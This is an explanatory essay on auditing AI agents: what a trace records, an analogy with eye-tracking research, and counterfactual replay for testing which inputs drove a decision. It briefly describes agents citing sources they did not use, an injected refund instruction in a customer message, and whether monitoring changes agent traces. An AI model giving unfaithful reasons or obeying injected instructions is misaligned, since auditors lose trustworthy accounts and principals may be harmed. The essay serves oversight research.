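# Do an AI agent's visible actions show which information drives its decisions?

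## What an agent's trace records and what people infer from it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as web search or email, and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Most of these agents leave a record of each run that includes the files they opened, the tools they called, the results that came back and the messages they wrote. Engineers call this record a trace (or a transcript or trajectory). When an agent does something surprising or expensive, people read the trace to find out why. To do that, they need to distinguish the information the agent had from the information that made it act as it did, and the two are easy to confuse.

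### How an agent runs

An agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which runs the model's tool calls and controls what text reaches it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the two working together.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to print README.md. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle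 repeats, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user.

The model does not retain earlier steps between calls, so it receives the history again each time. Its context window, the text it can read when it produces its next step, has a fixed maximum size that a long run can exceed. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a much shorter substitute. At step 80, a contract that the agent opened at step 3 may be in the context only as part of a summary, or not at all.

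An answer can also come from the model's parametric memory, which is the knowledge it learned in training and can use without looking anything up. This knowledge is stored in the numbers inside the network. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers, the company's Claude models search when a question depends on current prices or recent news, and answer directly when it depends on established facts or mathematics. When a model answers directly, the trace contains the answer but no source for it.

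### What a trace contains and what it lacks

Anthropic defines a trace broadly, as the complete record of a run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Some logs are nearly this complete. *TRACE*, the auditing software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), records the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the complete context before each model call, every tool definition and tool call, every file change, and every selection and insertion of a stored memory. With such a log, a researcher can read what the harness sent to the model at each step instead of guessing it from the final output.

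Many logs leave out much of what an agent read and produced. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording calls to AI models, advises developers to omit instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are bulky and often private. It recommends recording a tool's name but makes the tool's arguments and results optional. Under those defaults, an agent that read three files would leave a trace showing three calls to a file reader, without the files' names or contents. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of logs from agents working on the code-hosting site GitHub, includes runs whose logs give the prompt file's location and size but not its text.

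Web searches leave particularly incomplete records. Anthropic's search tool gives the developer each page's address and title but encrypts its text. The developer can read only the passages quoted in citations. Claude can also write code that filters the results before they reach the context window, so a page can appear among the results even though none of its text reached the model. A developer can also set the tool to leave out of the response any search results that the code has already processed, in which case the response may omit a page whose text did reach the model.

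In the Codex setup, even someone who logs everything on their own machine misses part of the prompt, because OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message. The model's reasoning comes back as a summary with an encrypted block, and compaction produces another encrypted block. A tool history may also show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the action, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes.

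The largest omission is the model's own computation. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t the action it takes and o_t what it observes in return. A log can capture actions and observations well. It captures the state only in part: a to-do list that the harness keeps can go into the log, whereas the values that the network computes on the way to its next word ordinarily do not. Nor does the log contain the training that shaped the network. Yet it is inside the network that a pile of documents turns into a decision. Many agents do write out some reasoning as they go, but Chaduvula and colleagues class this as self-reported and warn that it can diverge from what drove the behaviour.

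### One invoice, five questions

In an invented case, an accounts agent receives a $9,200 invoice from a furniture supplier for 40 chairs at $230 each. It opens the supply contract, which sets the price at $230 a chair, and then the purchase order, which is for 40 chairs. Next it opens an email thread in which the office manager writes that all 40 chairs have arrived and asks accounts to pay this week. The agent approves the invoice and says it did so because the price matches the contract.

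Did the agent "look at" the contract? Did it "rely on" it? Everyday words like these blur together five separate questions.

| Notion | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The harness delivered the information to the agent. | Did the text of the price clause reach the context window? |
| Uptake | The information registered in the agent's internal processing, whether or not it affected the action. | Did the model register that the contract price is $230? |
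| Use | The information made a causal difference: had it been different, the action would have been different or less likely. | If the contract had set the price at $200, would the agent have held the invoice? |
| Support | The information available before the action was enough to justify it, whether or not the agent relied on it. | Do the agreed price, the order and the delivery together justify payment? |
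| Citation | The agent named the information as its source or reason. | Did the agent point to the contract? |

A good trace directly establishes access and citation. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), which audits biomedical research agents, separately lists the documents an agent retrieved, the documents it read and the sentences it cited. Anyone with the three documents can judge support without examining the agent. Uptake is harder to establish because it happens inside the network. Use is also harder because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, and one run shows only what did happen. Testing for use requires changing the contract and running the agent again.

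The answers can differ. Suppose the agent approved the invoice because of the office manager's request, and would have approved it at any price. The contract still reached the agent, and the remark that the prices match suggests that the model registered its content. Together, the contract, the order and the email justify the payment, and the citation is accurate. But the agent did not use the contract to decide, and nobody would notice until a month later, when the supplier bills $260 a chair and the agent approves that invoice too.

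The email thread has the reverse problem in this version of the story. Its request to pay this week influenced the agent but is not evidence that the company owes the money. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, discusses such a case, in which a tool's output changes the final decision without justifying it. It treats influence and support as separate relations so that an auditor can record influence without implying support.

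In Wang and colleagues' terms, Use means only that the harness supplied an item to a step, which the table above calls access. They add that it "asserts no influence and no support". Two of their other relations correspond to use in the causal sense: Trigger, where an item caused a step to happen at all, and Depend-on, where it changed how the agent carried out the step.

Citations also need two separate checks. The first is whether the cited source supports the claim, which an auditor can confirm by opening the contract and finding the $230. Wang and colleagues define two errors at this level: a citation error, where the agent cites a source that does not support the claim, and an attribution gap, where the agent leaves out a source that does. The second check, citation faithfulness, is stricter because it requires that the model used the cited source for the claim. The agent that would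 have paid any price fails this second check, even though the contract confirms the $230.

### Three inferences and their hidden premises

*A²E* (2026), an auditing engine, stores a run as a tree of operations, each with a start time, an end time and a link to the operation that contains or launched it. According to the paper, the trace therefore records "the sequence of actions and their causal organization". This is right in a limited sense, since the tree can show that a given model call led to a given tool call. But it does not show which document in the prompt led the model to request the tool, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

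People tend to fill this gap with one of three inferences. Each depends on a premise that experiments can test, and later sections evaluate all three.

*It opened the contract, so the contract shaped the decision.* The premise is that an agent takes in whatever it opens, and that whatever it takes in makes a difference. The inference slips easily into ordinary engineering language. OpenAI, in its guide to web search, offers developers a list of every address that a search retrieved and describes it as "the complete list of URLs the model consulted". Retrieving a page is access; "consulted" suggests a good deal more. Opening things costs an agent little, and it may open a file only because its instructions tell it to. Wang and colleagues note that a step may take in ten items and depend on one. They also refuse to treat order in time as evidence of dependence, so the fact that the agent approved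 the invoice right after reading the email thread would not count for much. (Researchers who track people's eyes have long faced a similar gap between where a reader looks and what the reader processes.)

A document's content may influence an agent's decision even if the trace shows no call that opened the document. Suppose a company's payments policy says that invoices under $10,000 need no second signature, and the trace shows no call that opened the policy. It follows that the policy played no part only if opening a document is the sole way for its content to reach a decision and the trace lists every opening. Neither is safe to assume. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts its own instructions about permissions, a description of the working environment and any user instructions, which it gathers from several places. An accounts agent's harness could insert the signature rule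 in the same way, or add a note that the agent saved on an earlier run. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, returns a snippet of text with each search result, so a model can also read part of a page that it never opens. The office manager might have quoted the rule in the email thread. A model that has met thousands of such policies in training may also act on a typical one from parametric memory. When a provenance record (a map of which items fed into which steps) shows no dependency between two steps, Wang and colleagues take this to mean that nobody has established one, not that none exists.

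Tests can rely on the same premise. Anthropic's sample test for a coding agent that must fix a login flaw includes a check that the agent called the file-reading tool on the authentication code. That call is a reasonable sign of diligence, and Anthropic uses the example to illustrate the available checks. But an agent that printed the same code with a shell command, as Codex does when it reads README.md, would fail the check despite having the same access.

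An agent may cite a contract without having based its decision on it, because a citation made by the model is part of the model's output. Inferring that the contract was the basis assumes that the citation reports on the process that produced the decision. OpenAI makes this assumption in passing in its guide, which says that each citation in one of its interfaces marks the place in the answer "where those sources were used". Wang and colleagues sort the links in a record by whether the harness logged the link, a person or another model judged afterwards that it holds, or the agent declared it. They rank declared links as the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory it never mentions.

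Post-rationalization is one way an agent can end up citing a source that didn't drive its decision. The model reaches an answer first and then attaches a fitting source or reason. For example, an accounts agent might approve an invoice because the office manager asked, then cite the contract because approvals normally rest on contracts. Another agent might actually compare the invoice price with the contract price, and would have stopped if they differed. Both agents could leave the same trace, down to the wording of the citation.

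## What eye tracking shows about looking and processing

Psychologists have used eye trackers for decades, and the resulting records have much in common with an agent's trace. An eye tracker, usually a video camera pointed at the eye, logs where a person looks and for how long. It does not log what the person takes in, or whether or how it affects what they do next, so researchers have had to work out how much they can infer from a look.

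*The Changing Landscape* (Williams and Castelhano, 2019) reports that the eyes jump about three times a second. A jump usually takes less than 50 milliseconds, and people take in little during it. Between jumps, the eye rests on one spot in a fixation, which lasts roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds. The eye sees fine detail only through the fovea, a patch of the retina that covers about two degrees of the visual field, or roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. To see anything else sharply, a person has to move their eyes.

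### The eye-mind hypothesis

In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter published a theory of reading that rests on two assumptions. The eye-mind hypothesis is that readers process only the word they are looking at. The immediacy assumption is that they finish processing each word before they look away from it. If both are true, the time a reader spends looking at a word equals the time needed to process it, and a researcher can measure comprehension word by word with an eye-tracking camera.

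They had good reasons to think so. At a normal reading distance, people cannot extract the meaning of words in peripheral vision, so "a person can read only what he looks at", as Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter wrote in *Real Reading Behavior* (1980). Readers also pause much longer on some words than on others, and the extra time could fall on the word that needed extra work. When 14 undergraduates read short science passages from *Newsweek* and *Time*, they looked at almost every word, but spent longer on long and rare words, and longer on topics and definitions than on less important material. A full stop added about 73 milliseconds. On this basis, Thibadeau and colleagues built a computer model of a reader whose eye moves to the next word only after the model has finished with the current one.

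The model never fit perfectly, because readers sometimes skipped short words such as "the", "of" and "and". It had to allow for readers guessing such a word from context or glimpsing it at the edge of vision. Critics soon pointed out that gaze time mixes perception with comprehension, because most of its variation came from how many times the eye landed on a word rather than how long it stayed each time. More than thirty years later, much of Radach and Kennedy's (2013) review, *Eye movements in reading*, was still about how far word processing spreads beyond the word in view.

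Researchers outside the study of reading also took up the idea, partly because gaze is easy to record. Williams and Castelhano note that participants need no training to move their eyes, that most people are unaware of doing so several times a second, and that the record shows where they looked and in what order. An agent's trace is convenient in much the same way, because the agent produces it in order as it runs, and recording it takes little extra work.

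Direct evidence also links gaze and attention. In an experiment that Williams and Castelhano describe, James Hoffman and Baskaran Subramaniam had people attend to one location while moving their eyes to another. Participants' performance improved where their eyes were about to land, but not where they were trying to attend. So attention normally reaches the eyes' destination before the eyes do, and people cannot easily send it elsewhere during the move. Later studies complicated this a little, as Julie Golomb and colleagues found that some of the benefit briefly remains at the old position relative to the eye after the eye has moved.

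The reading researcher Keith Rayner defended a moderate form of the eye-mind hypothesis. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) quote his view in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that, most of the time, attention is either where the eye is or already on its way to where the eye will go next. Even so, a person can attend to a place without yet recognising what is there. Hooge and colleagues treat gaze as a stand-in for attention, which nobody can measure directly, and they describe the eye-mind hypothesis as more contentious than the software that detects eye movements. They also warn that once researchers stop arguing about a stand-in, newcomers may mistake it for what it stands for. OpenAI's description of retrieved pages as pages the model "consulted" could similarly lead readers to mistake retrieval for use.

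### Looking without seeing

After colliding with a motorcyclist, drivers often insist that they looked where the motorcyclist was but saw no one. Road-safety researchers named this error "looked but failed to see". In *Normal blindness*, Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) apply the name to a much wider range of misses, including typos that survive proofreading. The best-known example is Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris's experiment, in which people count basketball passes in a video and about half fail to report a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. People also miss things they are looking for. When asked to find a letter T among Ls, they typically answer that there is none on 5 to 10% of the trials that contain one in plain view.

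Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, which are small, white and round, and inserted a large, black, irregularly shaped picture of a gorilla into the scans. Radiologists missed the gorilla, although Wolfe and colleagues report that they almost always fixated on or near it. Someone who had only the gaze log would have concluded that the radiologists had examined the gorilla.

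Expertise does not obviously help people notice unexpected things. In the fingerprint study in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, experts and novices compared prints, one of which contained a gorilla. When the gorilla was large enough to span most of the print, 9 of 20 novices noticed it, but only 2 of 20 experts did. When it was small, 4 novices and 6 experts noticed it, a difference well within chance. These groups are small, and there is little research on medical experts either. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the effect in radiology. Some of them used clinically relevant surprises, such as a large breast mass, which makes the effect harder to dismiss as a product of using gorillas.

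Wolfe and colleagues explain these misses by the ordinary workings of vision. When the eyes rest on a spot, a person could identify any item within a certain region around it, but doesn't have time to identify them all. In their example of a T among Ls, the region holds about 17 letters. At the highest proposed rate, 40 to 50 items a second, a person could identify 8 to 12 letters in a fixation of 200 to 250 milliseconds. At 20 a second, which Wolfe and colleagues consider more plausible, a person could identify four or five. The other letters go unidentified, even though they lie inside the region where researchers often assume that people process everything.

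People choose which items to attend to based on what they are looking for. A radiologist searching for small white nodules attends to small white things, and this draws attention away from a big black gorilla.

People can miss an item even when they attend to it, because recognition takes time and they may move on too soon. Wolfe and colleagues illustrate this with a search for six targets at once, three of them specific objects (this drink, this bell, this shoe) and three of them categories (any animal, any fruit, any game). Deciding that a lemon counts as a fruit takes longer than recognising a particular drink. When the specific objects were much more common than the categories, people learned to move on quickly, and they missed the category targets at seven times the rate of the specific ones. Wolfe and colleagues see no reason to think that people attended to the lemon less often. However,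 they inferred this explanation from errors and response times rather than observing the process directly.

People rarely suspect any of this, because they always have a rough impression of the whole scene and are convinced that they saw everything in it. They are also bad at knowing where they have looked, so asking them is a poor way to correct the eye-tracking record.

People sometimes fixate a target without recognising it, and how often this happens varies too much between conditions for any single figure to serve as the human miss rate. *Fixated but Failed to See* (Nir, Auerbach-Asch and Deouell, 2026) puts the range across studies at 2% to 34%, depending on how conspicuous, common and specific the target is. In the paper's own search task, people failed to recognise the target on 26.2% of their eyes' visits to it. The task used easily recognisable objects, and participants could look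 back at examples of the targets whenever they liked, so forgetting what to look for should explain few of the misses. Removing the colour from the pictures raised the estimated error rate from about 24% to about 32%. The error rate was also about 20 percentage points higher for pictures of people and animals than for pictures of objects.

Changes are even easier to miss. In *Picture Changes During Blinks*, O'Regan, Deubel and colleagues (2000) showed people colour pictures of everyday scenes and altered something large each time the viewer blinked. The blink hides the moment of change, which would otherwise draw attention. *Implicit processing during change blindness revealed with mouse-contingent and gaze-contingent displays* (Chetverikov, Kuvaldina and colleagues, 2018) reports that in that experiment and a later one, people who were looking at the changing item still missed the change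 on around 40% of trials. Detecting a change takes more than recognising an object, because the viewer has to compare the present scene with a memory of the last one. In some of these misses, people may therefore have seen both versions well enough but failed to compare them.

### Recognising, deciding and reporting

In 1978 the radiologist Harold Kundel divided missed tumours into three kinds of error. In a search error, the radiologist's eye never reached the tumour. In a recognition error, the radiologist looked at the tumour but did not recognise it as suspicious. In a decision error, the radiologist noticed it, considered it and wrongly judged it harmless. A gaze log can reveal a search error, because it contains no fixations near the tumour. It cannot by itself distinguish a recognition error from a decision error, because in both cases the radiologist looked at the tumour and did not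 report it.

Decision errors matter here because they separate acquiring information from weighing it, and research on rare targets makes this separation clearer. People miss a target more often when it is rare, as weapons are for baggage screeners and tumours are for radiologists who screen for cancer. Wolfe and colleagues favour the explanation that people demand more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to detect it stays the same. In their model, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". When targets are rare, the starting point shifts towards "not a target", so the same evidence may no longer be enough for them to report a target. People also give up sooner on a search that has turned up nothing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) replied to the unified account in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the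 differences matter)*, and the contrast between failing to recognise a target and declining to report it is one good reason to keep distinguishing such failures.

People who report noticing nothing may also have processed some of what they missed. Inattentional blindness experiments, such as those with the unnoticed gorilla, normally ask people whether they noticed anything unusual and count a "no" as a failure to see. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports experiments on 25,000 people that tested this practice. In one experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to the side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told participants about the line and had them choose which side it had been on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing, 63.6% chose correctly,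 compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This effect is modest, and it was measured across the group. A group in which 27% knew the side and everyone else guessed would score about the same, so the result does not show that every person who said "no" had registered the line. However, people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing also scored above chance, and other experiments gave similar results for colour and shape.

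The same experiments measured how reluctant people are to say "yes". In one of them, 71% of the people who saw an extra item reported it, and 7.2% of the people who saw no extra item reported one anyway. Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating what people can perceive from how they choose to answer, combines these two figures in a measure of bias:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)].

H is the rate of correct "yes" answers, FA is the rate of false ones, and z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. If c is zero, people lean neither way, and if it is positive, they lean towards "no". Here c was 0.45, so people were cautious about answering "yes", perhaps because they doubted what they had seen or did not want to seem distracted from the task.

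Chetverikov and colleagues found evidence in eye movements that people process information they don't report. Their participants searched a flickering grid of 25 invented traffic signs for the one that kept changing. When participants missed the change, they still looked at the changing sign more often than at a comparable sign on trials where nothing changed, though each look was shorter.

### Attending without looking

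People can also attend to things they are not looking at, which psychologists call covert attention. Laboratory studies of it usually tell participants to keep their eyes on a central point and attend to something off to the side. Foulsham and Kingstone (2025) argue in *Covert orienting* that people attend covertly all the time in ordinary life, particularly around other people, and that eye-tracking studies mostly overlook it.

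In one example, pedestrians were walking with their heads lowered when an experimenter's accomplice raised either a hand to speak into a phone or an empty hand as if in greeting. Most pedestrians looked up at the greeting, but the phone gesture did not attract looks. Because they reacted differently to the two gestures, they must have distinguished them before moving their eyes, so a gaze log would show their interest starting later than it did.

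In a card trick, a magician drew people's gaze away with a social action, the kind people use to engage one another, and they missed the secret move. Other participants were told to keep their eyes on the cards. When the magician performed the social action, they missed the move too, even though they were looking in the right place. Foulsham and Kingstone conclude that the magician had drawn their covert attention away while their eyes stayed on the cards.

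Another magic trick shows that people can see something without looking at it. *Blinded by magic* (Barnhart and Goldinger, 2014) describes an experiment in which Gustav Kuhn and Benjamin Tatler made a cigarette vanish by dropping it into the magician's lap in full view. Only two of the 20 participants saw the cigarette fall, and they had been looking in much the same places as everyone else. When the participants watched the trick again, all of them saw the cigarette fall, but only four moved their eyes to it.

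Barnhart and Goldinger suspected that speed partly explained this. The cigarette was visible for about 140 milliseconds, and people need at least 150 to plan and make an eye movement even when they know where to look, so their eyes were unlikely to reach it in time. In Barnhart and Goldinger's own trick, a coin slid across a mat for about 550 milliseconds. Of the 33 people who saw the trick without any practice videos, 18 missed the coin, and this time their eye movements did differ from those of the people who saw it. Gaze can evidently help show what people take in when their eyes have enough time to respond, but more time doesn't guarantee this. The gorilla in the basketball video is visible for five seconds, and in a study by Daniel Memmert, neither how many times people fixated on it nor for how long in total predicted who noticed it.

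Chetverikov and colleagues tested whether people miss things they look at because their attention is elsewhere, which is known as covert attention. In one experiment, participants saw the traffic signs through a soft-edged window that followed the mouse. In another, the window followed their gaze, which made it harder to attend away from the point they were looking at. If straying attention caused the misses, people should have missed fewer changes with the gaze window. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 56% with the gaze window and 55% with the mouse window, and they took longer to find the change with the gaze window, about 10.4 seconds against 8.0. This suggests that straying attention is at most part of the explanation, although the two experiments used different participants and equipment, and the window was fairly large.

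This is consistent with Hoffman and Subramaniam's finding that, before the eye moves, attention has to go where the eye is going. That makes a look fair evidence of attention. But the finding doesn't rule out attending to something without ever looking at it, so the absence of a look is poor evidence of inattention.

Gaze is an even less reliable record of attention when other people are present, because they can see where someone is looking. In one of the studies that Foulsham and Kingstone discuss, participants had to observe a stranger. They looked straight at the screen when the stranger appeared on video. When the stranger was there in person, they tended to look elsewhere and watch covertly, without being told to, so their gaze pointed away from what they were attending to.

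People change where they look when they believe someone could see their gaze, for example when they think a CCTV camera is recording them. Psychologists create the same situation when they fit a participant with an eye tracker, so their data may show how people look when they know they are being recorded. Foulsham and Kingstone acknowledge that researchers know little about when people spontaneously separate gaze from attention, so it is hard to say how much everyday gaze data this affects. They expect this separation to vary with culture, which would suggest that people learn to control what their gaze reveals.

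### Where the comparison with agents holds and where it fails

Like a fixation on the gorilla, a logged call that opened a contract shows that the information was available, but not whether it had any effect. People can look at something without noticing it, or notice it and disregard it. Agents can also open evidence without using it. Measuring how often they do so requires experiments on agents, because the 26.2% and 40% figures come from people looking at pictures.

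Kundel's division applies well to agents because it does not depend on anatomy. Suppose, in the invoice case, that the purchase order is for 30 chairs but the agent pays for 40. The agent may never have opened the order, which would be a search error. It may have opened the order without the model registering the quantity, which would be a recognition error. Or the model may have registered the mismatch but treated the office manager's email about 40 delivered chairs as settling it, which would be a decision error. A complete log of what reached the model can reveal the search error. The other two errors can leave identical logs, and they call for different fixes. A clearer layout might fix the recognition error, while a stricter payment rule might fix the decision error.

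An agent's failure to mention something deserves the same caution as a participant's "no". If people can pick out the side on which an unnoticed line appeared, an agent that never mentions the office manager's email may still have acted on it. As with the pedestrians, the record may also show no look at something that mattered. A pedestrian catches a gesture from the corner of the eye, while a harness puts a signature rule into the prompt without any call to open it. In both cases, it is a mistake to infer that information had no influence because no look was recorded.

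People avert their eyes when they are being watched because they know how others will interpret a stare. The gaze experiments don't establish that an agent has a comparable reason to open different files when someone is monitoring it, so we need evidence from agents to determine whether monitoring distorts their traces.

The comparison fails most plainly at the eye, because a model has no fovea. When an agent opens a contract, the model receives all the text the harness passes on, and the last clause is as clear as the first. It also has no quarter-second limit that would leave 12 of 17 clauses unidentified. A shortage of time and sharp vision therefore explains many human misses but can't explain a model's. If a model fails to register a clause it received, the cause lies in how the network processes the text. If the log is complete, access is also easier to establish for an agent than for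 a person, because an auditor can look up the exact words the model received, while a gaze researcher has to estimate which words were clear enough to read.

Traces also lack an equivalent of gaze duration, the measure that made eye tracking so useful to Just and Carpenter. A reader who spends a second on a word is probably having trouble with it, but how long a file call takes mostly reflects the speed of the disk or network. The number of times an agent opens a file is not a much better measure of interest, because the agent may reopen a contract only because compaction removed the text from its context.

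When people look away from a page, it stops supplying them with information. An agent's harness resends the history at every step, so a contract that the agent opened at step 3 keeps reaching the model until compaction, even though the trace shows no further opening. The contract's price clause could go unused for twenty steps and then determine what the agent does at the next one. The time at which an agent opens a document is therefore a poor guide to when the document affects its decisions.

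An agent's memory has no clear counterpart in gaze data. People also bring knowledge to an experiment, but an eye tracker does not record it. Experimenters try to exclude it by testing people on things they could not have known beforehand, such as where a coin has just moved. Even then, they have to account for correct guesses. Barnhart and Goldinger describe a version of the vanishing trick in which Kuhn and John Findlay digitally removed the falling cigarette lighter from the video. No participant claimed to have seen how the lighter vanished, but when pressed for a guess, 40% correctly said that the magician had dropped it. An agent has far more knowledge to base a guess on, including parametric memory of many supply contracts and perhaps notes from its own earlier runs. A correct statement about a standard contract term is therefore weak evidence that the agent took it from the contract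 it opened.

Agents are much easier than people to test repeatedly. Someone who has seen the gorilla once will expect it the next time, so each participant in an inattentional blindness experiment can supply only one critical trial. The study of unreported lines and shapes therefore had to pool answers from thousands of people and treat them as one person's. An agent can restart from a saved point with no memory of the earlier run, as long as the harness also restores the agent's notes to their state at that point. The experimenter can then change only the contract price and see whether the agent still pays.

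## How to test whether an input drove a decision

Restarting an agent from a saved point with one input changed goes by the name of counterfactual replay. It turns "use" into something an experimenter can measure. Call the action A and the input as the agent received it x. The agent's use of x is then the difference

P(A | do(x), rest fixed) − P(A | do(x′), rest fixed),

where x′ is the changed input and "do" marks an input that the experimenter set, as opposed to one that merely turned up. In the invoice case, the experimenter could return to the moment before the decision and run the agent 100 times with the contract price at $230 and 100 times with it at $200. If the agent approves 97 times and 6 times, the estimated effect is 0.97 − 0.06 = 0.91. If it approves 97 times and 96 times, the contract price made almost no difference, even if the agent opened the contract first and quoted it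 afterwards.

Past logs cannot replace this experiment. An agent that pays most invoices that match their contracts, and few that don't, may be responding to the contracts or to how complete the paperwork is, because a supplier who gets prices wrong probably sends incomplete paperwork too.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the idea to whole runs. Shah's software can replace a tool's result, edit the history, force a different action or swap in another model. It then lets the agent continue and compares how often the run ends badly. In one example, a customer's message contains an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund and then issues it. The call that issued the refund stands out in the trace, but the agent had already decided on it one step earlier. Language models are poor at identifying the responsible step by reading the trace.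 Shah puts the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, at about 14%.

### Deleting, neutralising and contradicting

The result of a replay depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the original input.

Deleting the contract tests whether the agent would approve the invoice without it. But the deletion removes the delivery terms and any sign that a contract exists, along with the price, and the agent may hold the invoice simply because a file is missing. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme form of this problem. Removing the user's question disrupts a model's output whatever the evidence is, so a deletion test can attribute nearly all the influence to the question.

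Neutralising removes only the price from the contract, for example by making the clause refer to a price list that the agent does not have. This separates the effect of the price from the effect of the rest of the document. Contradicting changes the price, for example to $200, to test whether the agent acts on the new figure.

These tests can give different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent pays an invoice unless it sees a mismatch with the contract. It would approve the invoice with the contract deleted or with the price blanked out, and would hold it only when the contract price is $200. Someone who tried only deletion would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores contracts.

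In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compared deletion with contradiction on six small open models that answered questions from retrieved passages. They replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that reported the false value had relied on the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on its memory from training. They then tested whether deletion could distinguish these two groups of answers. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

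Leave-one-out removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It scored between 0.54 and 0.67. ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages and fits a simple linear model to the results. It scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. Abbas and colleagues think these scores are low because deleting a passage removes support from every possible answer at once. Putting a false date in the passage instead forces the model to choose between the passage and its memory.

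Tests that use contradictory information can also mislead. At first Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". This roughly doubled the apparent reliance on memory. The size of the change also mattered. One model kept to its memory in 4.6% of cases when dates moved by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200 years. The 14-billion-parameter model reported the false value but objected to the source in about a quarter of all cases. A test with a contract price of $2 might therefore show only that the agent rejects absurd contracts. To test whether the agent checks prices, an experimenter should use a wrong price that a real contract could contain.

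### Why one replay is not enough

Language models usually pick each word at random from several likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Suppose an agent approves a borderline invoice 60% of the time, whatever the contract price. If an experimenter runs it once with each of two contract prices, the two decisions will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the price will seem to have mattered when it didn't. The 95% margin of error on the difference in approval rates is still about 19 percentage points with 50 runs at each price, and about 10 with 200.

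Shah notes that commercial services still give varying outputs when randomness is turned down to the setting that should make the model always pick the most likely word. The outputs vary because rounding errors depend on how the provider batches requests. Some recent models do not accept that setting. A model replays exactly if it runs on the experimenter's own machine and handles one request at a time from a fixed random seed. Shah's software reports how often a replay reproduces the original action, which gives a baseline for judging any change.

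Giving both versions the same random seeds also reduces noise. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how much of each tool's output an agent should keep when it compresses its context, replays the agent from a saved snapshot once under the original settings and once with a single tool's output kept in full. It repeats this pair of runs with three shared seeds.

The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the same action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent choosing from a numbered menu. Option 2 is the cautious choice in one situation but means facing a lion in another, so comparing the numbers would make opposite decisions look identical. For the accounts agent, "approve" and "schedule for payment" might count as one action, and "approve, but query the price" as another. The experimenter should make this choice before seeing the results.

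### Freezing the later steps or letting them vary

The simplest way to replay a decision is to change the model's input at that point and examine only its next action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this method to test whether an agent's context management caused a failure. It keeps everything before the decision fixed, edits the context and samples several actions from each version. Rerunning the full task would take more compute and be harder to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

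When an input comes early in a run, the experimenter must also choose whether to let the agent redo the later steps. Suppose the agent opens the contract at step 3, writes a note at step 5 that the price matches, and approves the invoice at step 9. The experimenter changes the contract price to $200 at step 3 and lets the agent redo everything after that. The agent now notes a mismatch at step 5, and approvals fall from 97 in 100 runs to 6 in 100. This drop of 0.91 in the approval rate is the total effect of the contract price.

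The experimenter could instead freeze the later steps, including the original note, and rerun only the final decision. Approvals might then fall only to 85, a direct effect of 0.12, which would mean that most of the contract's influence reached the decision through the note. An auditor needs the total effect to learn whether the contract governed the payment, while an engineer needs the direct effect to learn whether the agent checks the contract again before it pays.

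Freezing the later steps creates a history that could never have occurred, such as a $200 contract followed by a note that the $230 price matches it, and the model may react to the inconsistency itself. Letting the later steps vary creates a different problem, which Shah encountered when redrawing steps at random. Redrawing an early, irrelevant step also redraws the important step after it, so the irrelevant step appears to have an effect. Shah's remedy is to look for the last step at which a redraw still clearly changes the outcome, and treat it as the point where the agent committed itself. Replays that continue to the end also need simulated tools, so that running 200 replays doesn't pay a real supplier 200 times.

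### When two documents are each enough

Suppose the purchase order also lists the price of $230 a chair. The experimenter blanks out the price in one document, then in the other, then in both, and runs the agent 100 times each way. These are invented results:

| Where the agent can read the price | Approvals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Contract and purchase order | 97 |
| Purchase order only | 96 |
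| Contract only | 97 |
| Neither | 11 |

Blanking out both the contract price and the order price lowers approvals by 86. Blanking out only the contract price lowers them by one, which is well within chance, and blanking out only the order price does not lower them at all. This is called overdetermination. Either document is enough for the decision, so neither seems to matter when tested alone.

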